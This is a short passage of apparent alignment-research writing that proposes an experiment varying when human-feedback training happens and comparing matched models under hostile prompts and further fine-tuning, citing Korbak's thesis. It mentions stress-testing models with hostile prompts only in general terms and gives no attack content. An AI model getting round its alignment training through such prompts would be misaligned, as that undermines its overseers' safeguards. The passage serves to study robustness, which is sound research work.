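For dispositions, the useful experiment would vary when alignment training happens and keep the divergence fixed. Researchers could train one model with human feedback throughout pretraining and another with the same feedback only at the end. They could then adjust the models until they behaved almost identically on ordinary prompts, and compare them under hostile prompts and after further fine-tuning. Korbak's thesis reports that a model trained with feedback from the start resisted hostile prompts better, but the models it compared weren't matched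 on ordinary prompts. Further fine-tuning alone would be a poor test without a control for abilities, because it can also erode mathematical skill gained through reinforcement learning.
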